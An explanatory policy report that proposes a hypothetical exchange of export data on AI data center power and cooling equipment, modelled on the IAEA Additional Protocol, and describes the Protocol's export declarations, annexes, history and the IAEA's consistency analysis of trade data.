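# Sharing export data on AI data center power and cooling equipment, on the model of the IAEA Additional Protocol

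## What would an exchange of equipment export data be for?

In an equipment exchange, states would tell an international body what large power and cooling equipment they export and where it is going. The body would compare those reports with what importing states say about their own data centers, to help check compliance with an international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The model is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary nuclear non-proliferation agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under it, governments report their exports of certain nuclear equipment, and the Agency uses the reports to look for activities that a state has not declared. No state has yet signed an agreement limiting AI, so the exchange is hypothetical.

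### What an AI agreement would have to verify

Most proposals for such a treaty limit computing, because training an advanced model occupies thousands of specialized chips for months, and inspectors can count chips but not ideas. One draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip from 2022 that researchers still use as a unit of computing power. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware that does the work of one.

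*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the two tasks involved in checking such rules. First, inspectors must confirm that the computing a state has declared follows the rules, meaning that the owner ran what it reported and that the resulting model has the required properties. Second, they must confirm that the declarations leave out nothing large. Missing computing could have taken place during unrecorded hours at a data center that inspectors already know about, or at an undeclared data center, which is one that the state has not reported although the agreement requires it to.

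Export records for power equipment could help only in finding undeclared data centers, since they contain nothing about what a known data center computes. This role is narrow but may be valuable. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is about as strong as that check.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined the measures in eight proposals and asked at what size of facility each would stop working. They concluded that tracking new chips and supervising known ones would hold up fairly well as the limits tightened, while finding hidden computers would fail first. Under limits as strict as those in the draft treaty, even a modest hidden site could break the agreement. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass the banned 10^24 FLOP in under three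 hours, 10,000 in a little over a day, 1,000 in about twelve days and 100 in about four months.

### Why power and cooling

Most of the literature starts with tracing the chips themselves. A handful of companies make advanced chips and their memory, so an inspector could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to its rack. Chips that left the factory before tracking began are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15% of the total. They expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further investigation. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

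Breaking a rule on AI training requires running chips, which takes electricity. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that has to be removed from the building, and the power and cooling equipment is much bulkier than the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents as a building of roughly 2,000 square meters with an array of cooling towers beside it. Cooling towers are unusual for a building that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

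Koopmanschap and Barten also report a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They concede that their threshold for reliable detection, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this one analysis. The threshold also depends on nobody trying to hide the site.

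Harack, Trager and colleagues come closest to the reasoning behind an equipment exchange in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that if a treaty makes states declare where their data centers are, even coarse information about the power system could reveal undeclared ones. They add that states regard their grid layouts as sensitive and may not want to share them.

All of this concerns equipment that is already installed. An export record would show the same equipment earlier, at the point of sale, and would come from the seller's government instead of the state under suspicion. It would also be separate from the chip trade, so a state with smuggled chips would still have to obtain transformers. These claims about export records are inferences from the works above, and none of those works makes them.

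Several of the same researchers doubt that power is the right thing to watch. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because electricity has so many other uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could secretly use 100,000 H100s by spreading them over 20 data centers of 5,000 each, because developers are learning to train one model across many distant sites. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which they consider too little to reveal the site. Chips also do more work per watt every year, so a given amount of computing needs less and less power equipment.

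### The equipment and its units

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses energy, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. An H100 chip draws 700 watts by itself, and somewhat over a kilowatt once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. A data center with 10,000 of these chips therefore draws about 10 MW, and one with 100,000 draws well over 100 MW. Four kinds of machine deliver that power and remove the heat.

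**Transformers** change the voltage of alternating current. Grids send power over long distances at high voltage because this takes less current, so less energy is lost in the wires, but computers need low voltage. Inside a transformer, current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of the voltages. A large AI site usually has a few very big transformers in its own substation, which lower the voltage from 100,000 volts or more to tens of thousands. Smaller ones beside the buildings lower it to a few hundred.

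Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are voltage multiplied by current. In an alternating supply the two can swing slightly out of step, and only the part that is in step does useful work:

power in MW = rating in MVA × power factor

The power factor lies between 0 and 1. A site that draws 100 MW at a power factor of 0.95 needs about 105 MVA of transformers. Transformers are rated in MVA because their heating depends on the full voltage and current, whether or not the two are in step. Operators also buy spares so that one failure does not stop the site. A reader of an export declaration (a state's report of a particular shipment) would therefore learn the most power that a site could draw through the equipment, but the actual load might be much lower.

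**Gas turbines** generate electricity on site. They compress air, burn gas in it and use the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. Their capacity ranges from a few megawatts to several hundred. Data center developers buy them as backup or when the local grid cannot connect a site soon enough. On-site generation can complicate verification. Scher and colleagues rely on large transmission lines, which are visible from space, to identify big power users, but a site with its own turbines may not need such a line. The site would still need a fuel supply and would have had to buy the turbines.

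**Chillers** cool water in the same way a refrigerator cools food. A refrigerant absorbs heat from the water as it evaporates, then a compressor raises its pressure and it releases the heat on the other side of the machine. In an air-cooled chiller, fans blow the heat away. A water-cooled chiller transfers it to a second water circuit that ends in a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Engineers in the United States rate chillers in tons of refrigeration, each equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so a 10 MW site needs roughly 2,800 tons of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site of around 1 MW would use air-cooled chillers like those in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a site with a hundred chips could fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

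**Coolant distribution units** help cool chips that run too hot for air alone. The unit filters liquid and pumps it through metal plates on top of the chips, then transfers the heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger that keeps the two liquids separate. Of the four machines, this one is the most closely tied to dense computing, since a steel mill needs transformers but has almost no use for a coolant distribution unit. It is not specific to AI, though, because conventional supercomputers also use it. Scher and Thiergart observe that some H100s are air-cooled and that a determined state could probably disguise the difference.

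### The nuclear model

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, states report on their nuclear material, inspectors visit and take measurements, and analysts compare the results. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the aim of safeguards as independent assurance that nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of its nuclear material. In 2024, safeguards covered 190 states and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

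*Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) describes the Additional Protocol as a voluntary supplement, based on a 1997 model text, that gives the IAEA more tools to verify the absence of undeclared nuclear activities. One of these tools is the export declaration, which is due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, according to the US government fact sheet *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (NNSA, 2021). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes the system's strength to cross-checking, in which the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and what it learns from open sources and other governments. An equipment exchange would use the same kind of comparison to look for undeclared data centers.

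*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls IAEA safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, but argues that the comparison fails because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas an AI system's abilities have no physical counterpart. An exchange of equipment export data would avoid part of this objection, since electrical transformers are at least as easy to count as centrifuges. It faces a different objection, however, because the Protocol's export list consists largely of items made for nuclear use, while a transformer works equally well for a data center, a smelter or a town.

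### Where the idea comes from

No government, institute or author appears to have proposed an equipment exchange, but the idea combines parts of existing proposals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes closest, suggesting that governments use customs data to track the key components of large AI computing facilities. Baker and colleagues mention documents from data center suppliers as a way to find hidden sites, but include this among supplementary measures that they consider too limited or too easy to evade to use alone. Krawec imagines data center operators sending a central authority a confidential inventory of their hardware, including cooling systems, but considers this unlikely because no such authority exists.

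Other work focuses on chips or money. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers tracing chips through export documents, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends using financial and procurement intelligence to find computing spread over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in their eight proposals into categories that include illegal chip trade, chip production and power consumption, but not trade in power or cooling equipment. The supply-chain tracking in the draft by Scher and colleagues likewise covers the makers of chips and servers.

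The gap may be an oversight, or it may reflect a judgment that chips are the better target. Scher and Thiergart defend that judgment openly, although they would also monitor data center construction.

Whether the exchange belongs in an agreement depends on how useful it would be and whether states would take part. It would be useful only if the equipment crossed a border and the trade records made it possible to distinguish a large undeclared site from the factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers that buy the same machines. Participation is doubtful because the Additional Protocol, the model for the exchange, is optional, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the states that cause the most concern are free to decline it.

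## What must states declare under the Additional Protocol?

Additional Protocols follow a common template, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts all of its measures, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose among them. Article 2.a lists ten kinds of information a state must supply, from maps of nuclear sites to plans for the next ten years. Two concern equipment. Article 2.a.(ix) covers exports of the items listed in Annex II, and Article 2.a.(iv) covers the domestic manufacturing and related work described in Annex I.

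### What goes into an export declaration

For each export of a listed item, the government must report what the item is, the quantity, where in the receiving country the buyer will use it, and the date of export. The treaty text contains little more than that, so the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provide the detail. The guidelines are only advisory, but with minor exceptions every state that filed before 2004 followed them.

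A government identifies an item by its paragraph number in Annex II and any other details that help identify it, such as dimensions, capacity, material, serial numbers and the maker's name and address. It reports quantity as a count for equipment and a weight for materials. It gives the location of intended use as the name and address of the company or organization that will use the item. The guidelines include a sample declaration in which an invented country, Ruritania, reports sending three copper vapor lasers to a firm called Lasers Limited in Exportania on 15 May 2001, and lists the lasers' serial numbers and the firm's address.

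The address would be the most useful detail for anyone looking for an undeclared data center. Trade statistics usually show only which country bought a machine, but an analyst can check whether an address appears in the importing state's own declarations. The address may be wrong or out of date, though, because the exporter normally gets it from the buyer, and Article 2.a.(ix) does not require another report if the buyer later moves the item within the country.

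Because governments have 60 days after each quarter to file, a shipment that leaves on 1 January may not appear in a declaration until the end of May. A state with no listed exports in a quarter still files a form marked "Nothing to declare", which lets the Agency distinguish a quarter with no exports from one the government failed to report.

The duty to declare exports covers exports to every country, including those without an Additional Protocol. A state without one does not have to declare its own exports or factories, but states that have joined must still declare what they sell to it.

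### Importers confirm only when asked

Importing states have no routine duty to declare the equipment they receive. They must confirm a transfer only if the Agency asks about that specific transfer, and they then have 60 days to answer. Otherwise, the Agency has only the exporter's declaration for each shipment, with none from the importer to check it against.

The Protocol treats some materials more strictly. When a state exports more than ten metric tons of raw uranium for non-nuclear use, both it and the importing state must declare the transfer each year. For nuclear material in general, Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* describes a long-standing practice called transit matching, in which the Agency compares the shipper's report with the receiver's.

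Even when an importing state confirms a transfer, its answer is not fully independent. According to the IAEA's guidelines, the Agency's request names the exporting country and passes on the item, quantity and location that country reported. A government with something to hide would therefore learn what the Agency already knew. The importing state confirms the reported details and adds the date of arrival, or answers "not received". In the specimen, Ruritania confirms that 24 control rods from Industralia reached its reactor on 1 November 2001.

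Under Article 5.b of the IAEA's model text, inspectors may seek access to a location that the importing state identified in its confirmation. Such a visit is one form of complementary access, the Protocol's term for the extra inspections it allows.

An equipment exchange that copied these rules would also have only one report of most shipments. To compare two reports of the same shipment, it would have to require routine import declarations or obtain the importing state's customs records.

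### What Annex II covers

Annex II runs to 42 pages and sorts its contents into seven categories.

| Category | Purpose | Examples of listed items |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors and their equipment | Sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which also creates plutonium | Pressure vessels, control rods, coolant pumps |
| Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Slow down neutrons so that the reaction continues | Heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite |
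| Reprocessing plants | Separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel | Machines for chopping up used fuel |
| Fuel fabrication plants | Make fuel for reactors | A general description only |
| Enrichment plants | Raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction | Centrifuge rotor tubes |
| Heavy water plants | Produce heavy water | Exchange towers |
| Uranium conversion plants | Change uranium from one chemical form to another | Systems for making uranium hexafluoride gas |

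The categories differ greatly in detail. Enrichment takes up well over half of the pages, while the entry for fuel fabrication names no machines and refers only to equipment that handles the flow of nuclear material or seals the material into its casing. Vague entries like this make it harder for a government to know what to report. In May 2023 a group that included staff of the European Commission and the IAEA discussed the problem at a safeguards conference. *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that states sometimes leave out parts of larger plants, or components going to a laboratory or pilot project, because they do not think these need declaring.

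Some entries apply only above a certain quantity. A state must declare zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, when exports pass 500 kilograms in twelve months. For nuclear-grade graphite the threshold is 30 metric tons to any one country in twelve months.

Most entries also cover an item only if it is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The phrase comes from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from supplying such equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. Mayhew explains that the Protocol's drafters used the phrase to limit the list to items with only a nuclear use. For example, the list includes vessels built to contain a reactor core but not other metal vessels.

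Annex II already contains some power and cooling equipment that meets this condition. The IAEA's model text lists power supplies for the large magnets used in one enrichment method if they can continuously deliver at least 500 amperes at 100 volts or more while holding the current or voltage steady to within 0.01% over eight hours. That minimum output is only 50 kilowatts, enough for a few dozen H100 chips. These power supplies are distinctive because of their steadiness rather than their size. The list also includes heat exchangers for cooling uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Those for gaseous diffusion plants must be made of materials that resist the gas, and they must leak so little that the pressure inside changes by less than 10 pascals an hour under a pressure difference of 100,000 pascals. A specialist could recognize either machine from its specifications,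 but could not recognize a data center's transformers that way.

The drafters did have to deal with equipment that other industries also use. According to notes in Annex II, much of the machinery for producing heavy water and converting uranium is common in the chemical industry, but little of it is available off the shelf because plants order it to their own specifications. The notes add that ordinary items can together form a system that is especially designed for nuclear use. Another note, on centrifuge plants, says that some of the parts are easy to make but that the number of them can be an important sign of their purpose. A similar argument could apply to data centers, since an order for fifty chillers to a single address might indicate their purpose even though one chiller would not. This is an inference from the nuclear list, and it works only if the declarations give addresses.

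Graphite comes closest of the listed items to a general-purpose product, because graphite that meets Annex II's purity and density criteria has many uses outside reactors. In the specimen declaration in the IAEA's guidelines, a factory in the fictional state of Ruritania produces about 600 tonnes a year and sells all but about ten tonnes for non-nuclear purposes. The Protocol lets the exporting government decide whether a shipment is for a reactor. Governments therefore don't have to report every sale, but the Agency depends on their judgment and on what the buyer told the seller. An equipment exchange that required reports only on transformers "for AI use" would have the same weakness, since a state building a secret data center would have good reason to describe the data center as something else.

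The Protocol does not permanently confine Annex II to nuclear equipment. Sevini and colleagues note that the annex's title was worded to allow dual-use items, which have both nuclear and other applications, and argue that future entries need not meet the "especially designed or prepared" condition. A similar reporting system could therefore legally cover general-purpose equipment. The nuclear experience offers little evidence on whether such reports would be useful, because the Board has never added dual-use items to the annex.

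### Manufacture at home

Export declarations do not cover equipment that a state makes for itself. Annex I partly fills this gap by listing 15 activities that a state must declare if they take place on its territory. They include manufacturing centrifuge rotor tubes, making nuclear-grade graphite, producing heavy water and constructing hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

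For each location, the state gives an address, describes the work and indicates its scale. One workshop in the IAEA's sample declaration can make about 200 rotor tubes a year and made 20 during the reporting period. The state must declare manufacturers even if they export everything they make. It need not declare the ability to make an item that nobody is making, so the Agency would not learn from these declarations about an idle factory that could start work later.

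Annex I is much shorter than Annex II because its drafters concentrated on the steps that matter most for obtaining weapons material. Mayhew quotes Richard Hooper, then an IAEA director, who told negotiators that the aim was to list every known process for obtaining nuclear material and to identify signs of each one. Hooper distinguished between signs that establish that such a process exists and signs that merely suggest it. Beryllium metal only suggests it, because other materials can do the same job. Boron-10 is used in reactor control rods and has other uses, so it does not necessarily imply anything improper. According to Goodman and Stern, an early draft of Annex I included both materials, but the final version left them out.

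By Hooper's standard, transformers and chillers would only suggest that a data center is present. They might still be worth declaring, but mainly for use with other evidence. An equipment exchange would also need a counterpart to Annex I, with reports on domestic manufacture or sales, to cover countries that make their own transformers and cooling equipment.

### How one country collects the information

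Companies do most of the exporting, so a government that joins the Protocol needs a way to get the details from them. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the reports and runs the national database.

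Exporters use one of two nearly identical forms. Nuclear sites that the IAEA has selected for safeguards file Form AP-M, and other companies file the version in BIS's *Form AP-13 Exports of Specified Equipment and Non-Nuclear Material*. The *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011) reproduces Form AP-M with its instructions. A company completes a separate form for each export, giving the item's Annex II paragraph number, dimensions, capacity, material and serial number, the manufacturer, the quantity, the importing organization's name and street address, and the date. The IAEA asks governments for almost exactly these details, so officials can pass them on with little further work.

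Reports are due 15 days after each quarter ends under *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. That leaves the government about 45 days to check them and send its own declaration to the IAEA.

Form AP-N is for imports, and a site completes it only when the NRC passes on a request from the IAEA. The site reports what it received, when it received it, and the building and, if necessary, the room where the item is or was. If the item never came, the site writes "not received". The *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* allows 30 working days to return the form. Other companies use Form AP-14 and have 30 calendar days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Both periods fall within the 60 days that the Protocol gives the government to respond.

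The burden on industry is light. The handbook estimates that about 129 organizations have to report under the US rules, and that the forms take them a total of 844 hours a year and cost $43,205, or about six and a half hours and $335 each. Few organizations do work that the Protocol covers, and those that export listed equipment already need an export license, so the government knows who they are.

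Far more companies make transformers and chillers, and most of their exports need no license. Goodman and Stern recall that Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general in 1997, said the Protocol would require states to have some form of export control, if only to know what was entering and leaving. States would have to set up such a system for power and cooling equipment or take the information from customs declarations. The US cost figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of exchanging equipment data.

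### From Iraq to compulsory reporting

In the early 1990s, IAEA investigators in Iraq found a secret nuclear program that had depended on imported equipment and materials, some specialized for nuclear use and some dual-use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, already had a "Trigger List" of nuclear equipment that its members would sell only if safeguards applied. After the discoveries in Iraq, it added guidelines for dual-use goods.

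In February 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed to the Board of Governors, the Agency's main decision-making body between its annual conferences, that states be required to report nuclear exports and that the Agency verify the reports. Goodman and Stern describe how the plan shrank over the following year. A revised version in June dropped verification but kept universal reporting. The Board would not endorse a universal duty either, but many of its members were willing to report voluntarily. In February 1993 it approved the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which governments could report their trade in nuclear material and their exports of listed equipment to the Agency. The Board adopted the suppliers' Trigger List as the list of equipment, citing convenience.

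By 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to the voluntary reporting scheme, but few had submitted reports. Goodman and Stern's explanation is that compulsory reporting under the Additional Protocol has replaced the scheme. This explanation is supported by the IAEA's guidelines, under which states should not repeat in the scheme what they have already declared under the Protocol. The low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that governments would join a voluntary exchange of equipment data and then fail to share it. Reports from before 1997 would be a better test.

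Compulsory reporting came out of a wider reform called Programme 93+2. IAEA staff divided the programme's measures into those the Agency could carry out under its existing powers and those that needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol supplied. The Board's Committee 24 negotiated the text, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997, just over five years after the first proposal for compulsory export reports.

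The negotiators accepted Annex II with little debate because they took it from the voluntary scheme. They argued at length over Annex I, which was new. For example, some states considered it essential to list tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, and others disagreed. The chair eventually proposed adopting only the items everyone accepted and leaving the rest for later amendment.

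### Why the lists have not changed

The Board expected to revise both annexes from time to time. Article 16.b lets it amend them on the advice of a working group of experts, and a change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. Mayhew (2023) notes that an amendment would automatically update the annexes of every Additional Protocol, without a separate negotiation with each state.

Any IAEA member may send an expert to the working group, and Goodman and Stern expect the group to decide by consensus unless its participants choose otherwise, so a few determined states could probably prevent it from recommending a change.

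The Agency came closest to revising the annexes through Committee 25, which the Board set up in 2005 to consider ways of strengthening safeguards. In 2006 the IAEA's staff suggested that the committee recommend a working group to review the annexes. The committee met six times over two years but could not agree on any recommendation, including this one. Mayhew reports that many saw the committee as a political exercise. Sevini and colleagues suggest that governments may also resist a revision because they fear having to change their national laws. They add that the Agency's staff and its member states would each prefer the other to act first.

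As of May 2023, the Board had never amended either annex, but the Trigger List, on which Annex II was based, had gone from its second revision in 1995 to its fourteenth in 2019. Sevini and colleagues count ten additions to the list between 1997 and 2013, including heat exchangers for reactors in 1997. A member of the suppliers' group must therefore apply the group's export rules to these heat exchangers but need not declare them to the IAEA.

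It is less certain that the annexes remain unchanged in 2026. The US reporting rule in July 2026 still referred to nuclear facilities and equipment, graphite, and deuterium, the ingredient of heavy water. This is consistent with the 1997 list, but the wording is broad enough that a modest amendment to the annexes might not have required changing it.

A fixed list would cause more trouble for data centers than for enrichment plants, because data center technology changes faster. A list written when air cooling was the norm for AI chips might have left out coolant distribution units. An AI agreement would need an amendment procedure that states actually use.

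Goodman and Stern suggest a way around the deadlock in the nuclear case. The Voluntary Reporting Scheme has its own list, which the Board can change without invoking Article 16.b, as it did in 1994 and 1996. Willing states could begin reporting against an updated version of it, and the Board could decide later whether to make the additions compulsory for all states with a protocol.

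## How does the IAEA check the declarations?

Export declarations are useful to the IAEA mainly because analysts can compare them with what the exporting state has declared about its own factories, what the importing state has declared about its nuclear program, and customs records of trade between the two. If the accounts differ, the Agency asks the government to explain and may also send inspectors.

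The IAEA uses these comparisons in state evaluation, in which a group of specialists assembles what the Agency knows about a country's nuclear activities and looks for contradictions. The Agency calls this search consistency analysis. Goodman and Stern explain that evaluators examine each source separately before combining them, and consider how reliable and detailed each one is.

The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use only after it has addressed every inconsistency it found. According to its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), 129 states then had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The Agency reached this conclusion for 70 of them. For the other 59, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed, so it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful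 use.

### What an analyst compares

Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, follows Malin Ardhammar, who often starts the day by asking whether a country has traded any goods relevant to safeguards. Ardhammar gathers the state's declarations, records of the IAEA's own technical aid to the country, industry websites and trade databases such as Comtrade, which the United Nations runs. Ardhammar then checks whether the sources agree on four things:

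- the type and quantity of goods
- the date and place of each transaction
- the names and addresses of supplier and recipient
- the nuclear activities and facilities described

Analysts regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts. They look at carbon fiber, lasers, mass spectrometers and similar products only when a particular case requires it, because these have many ordinary uses.

The Agency also compares states' export declarations with import declarations. But importers confirm a shipment only on request, so there is often no import declaration to compare. Trade data partly fill the gap. If a database shows a nuclear-related export that the exporting state never declared, Goodman and Stern would count that as an inconsistency to resolve.

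The IAEA also uses evidence that does not depend on governments' declarations. *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) describes how the Agency's analysts search business directories for companies that could make nuclear equipment, then find out what each one does. A state would attract attention if it declared no manufacturing but had a firm advertising precision-made centrifuge parts.

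Declarations are useful even when they are consistent. Records of what a country makes and imports help analysts judge its industrial capability, and so estimate how long it would need to obtain material for a weapon by various routes. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) classes a route as near term if it would take two years or less and as long term if it would take five or more. The Agency concentrates its checks on the shorter routes and the most sensitive material.

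### The rotor tubes of State A

*States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP) and the significance for safeguards* (Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues, 2014) uses a fictitious case to show how the comparison works. State A is expanding its declared enrichment plant. It declares that in the past year it made about 10,000 rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders inside gas centrifuges, and assembled about 3,000 centrifuges. It also declares exporting 1,000 tubes to State B.

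The figures raise several questions about State A:

- Do its exports correspond to manufacturing that it has declared?
- Does the number of tubes it makes match what its own plant needs plus what it exports?
- If its own plant does not need the tubes, do they appear as exports?

They raise others about State B:

- Does it assemble centrifuges and, if it has an Additional Protocol, has it declared doing so?
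- Does it have a declared enrichment plant, and do its imports and assembly work match the number of centrifuges the plant is installing?
- Has it sold tubes or finished rotors on to anyone else?
- Do other exporters' declarations or trade statistics show that it is importing more equipment of this kind?

For both states, analysts would also check whether the sale fits any known agreement on nuclear trade or cooperation, and whether such agreements have led to exports that should appear in the declarations.

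Sevini and colleagues ask whether State A's numbers are consistent but leave the question open. An analyst would need to know the centrifuge's design before accusing State A, because the number of tubes per centrifuge depends on it. After the export, State A has 9,000 tubes for 3,000 centrifuges. If each centrifuge contains one tube, 6,000 tubes are unaccounted for. But Annex II also covers rotors made of several cylinders joined together, and with three in each rotor, 3,000 centrifuges would use all 9,000 tubes. Stockpiles, spares and tubes that failed inspection could also explain a surplus.

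State B is a simpler case. A rotor tube has almost no use outside a centrifuge, so if State B has declared no enrichment plant and no assembly work, the Agency has reason to ask why it bought a thousand of them. If State B has no Additional Protocol, it has no duty to declare the assembly work, and State A's report may be the only sign of the sale the Agency receives.

The comparison works because a state's need for rotor tubes is easy to estimate from the number of centrifuges it has. A verification body could try the same with transformers, but it would have to estimate how many a country's grid, factories and towns need before it could say that any were left over.

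### From a list of equipment to customs codes

Customs authorities classify goods under the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System, which sorts them into about 5,000 groups. Each group has a six-digit code that is the same in every country, and some countries add digits of their own. Trade databases have no heading for rotor tubes, for example, so before looking up trade in a listed item, an analyst has to work out which code an exporter would have used.

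*Understanding nuclear trade* (Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, 2010) illustrates the problem using pressure transducers, which convert pressure into an electrical signal. Enrichment plants use certain types to measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride gas, while chemical plants and semiconductor factories use them for process control. In the international classification, chapter 90 covers optical, measuring and medical instruments, heading 9026 covers instruments that measure liquids and gases, and code 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure. The international code goes no further, so the controlled transducers share it with ordinary pressure gauges. The European Union splits it into three ten-digit codes, but these separate instruments by how they work, not by whether they would suit an enrichment plant.

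One customs code covers many products, and one listed item can fall under several codes. A search on a single code will therefore return much irrelevant trade and may still miss some relevant trade.

Versino and colleagues built a program called The Big Table to help analysts find the right codes. It stores tables in which experts have matched one official list to another, and can link them. For example, the European Union has a table that matches its list of controlled goods to customs codes, and another table matches the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods to the European list. By combining the two, the program can suggest customs codes for items on the suppliers' list, although nobody has matched that list to the codes directly. When a list changes, experts need only match the new version to the old one. Analysts can also attach notes, such as an item's usual price. The IAEA's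 trade analysts were using the program by 2010.

Price helps narrow the records further. For each exporter and month, trade statistics give the total value of the goods sold under a code and the quantity, from which an analyst can calculate an average price:

unit value = value of trade ÷ number of items traded

A controlled transducer costs about $1,000, more than an ordinary gauge and less than the most sophisticated instruments. Versino and colleagues took two years of monthly exports to an unnamed country under code 9026.20 and kept only the records with a unit value between $800 and $1,200. They suggest that the remaining records could justify asking what the goods were. They do not report whether any of the shipments contained controlled transducers, so the example does not show how often such leads are right.

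The filter is reliable only when few items are traded, because a monthly average can hide the prices of individual items. Suppose a country buys ten controlled transducers at $1,000 each and 990 ordinary gauges at $20 each from the same exporter in one month. The average is about $30, so the filter discards the record. If the country instead buys 50 gauges at $20 each and 50 laboratory instruments at $1,980 each, the average is exactly $1,000, and the filter flags the record even though it includes nothing of interest.

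Records of individual shipments avoid the averaging. They can include a description of the goods, the date, the price and the names of the buyer and seller. Private companies sell such records, but each country decides what to release. In 2010 the records available for the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain covered only imports. Trade statistics also have gaps, because the European Union and some other countries withhold figures that would reveal the value of a single shipment. This could conceal a rare purchase of specialized equipment.

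Both kinds of data also come from what traders tell customs, so a smuggler can give a false code or price. The nuclear analysts accept these weaknesses because trade data cover goods that the Protocol does not. For example, pressure transducers are on the suppliers' dual-use list but not in Annex II, so no government has to declare exporting them.

Filtering by price would be less useful for power equipment than for transducers. Controlled transducers have their own price range, which separates them from gauges. Large transformers cost more than small ones, so price would help identify them, but smelters and city substations buy large transformers as well as data centers do.

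### When the figures disagree

If an inconsistency remains after these checks, the IAEA staff member responsible for the country can write to its government. Goodman and Stern distinguish two kinds of letter. In a letter under Article 2.c of the Protocol, the Agency asks the state to expand on or clarify something it has declared. In the fictitious case, the Agency might ask State A how many tubes go into each centrifuge. In a letter under Article 4.d, the Agency raises a specific question or inconsistency and asks the state to help resolve it. The Agency may also use this letter to request complementary access if it thinks a visit is the right way to settle the matter.

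The Agency made 183 complementary access visits in 51 states in 2018, including 41 in Iran and 24 in Japan, according to its implementation report for that year. The Protocol also allows these visits as routine checks on declared sites, so many have nothing to do with a suspected inconsistency. A better indication of how often the Agency follows up on questions and inconsistencies is the number of statements it sends to tell states the outcome. It sent 24 in 2018 and 17 in 2017. These statements cover every kind of declaration, so the number that began with an export is probably smaller.

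The IAEA's letters are useful only if states answer them. In 2018, a quarter of states had no established safeguards authority or responsive contact, and in another quarter the authority did not respond satisfactorily to the IAEA's requests. The IAEA also reported that several states had done too little to help resolve its questions, including whether their declarations were correct and complete.

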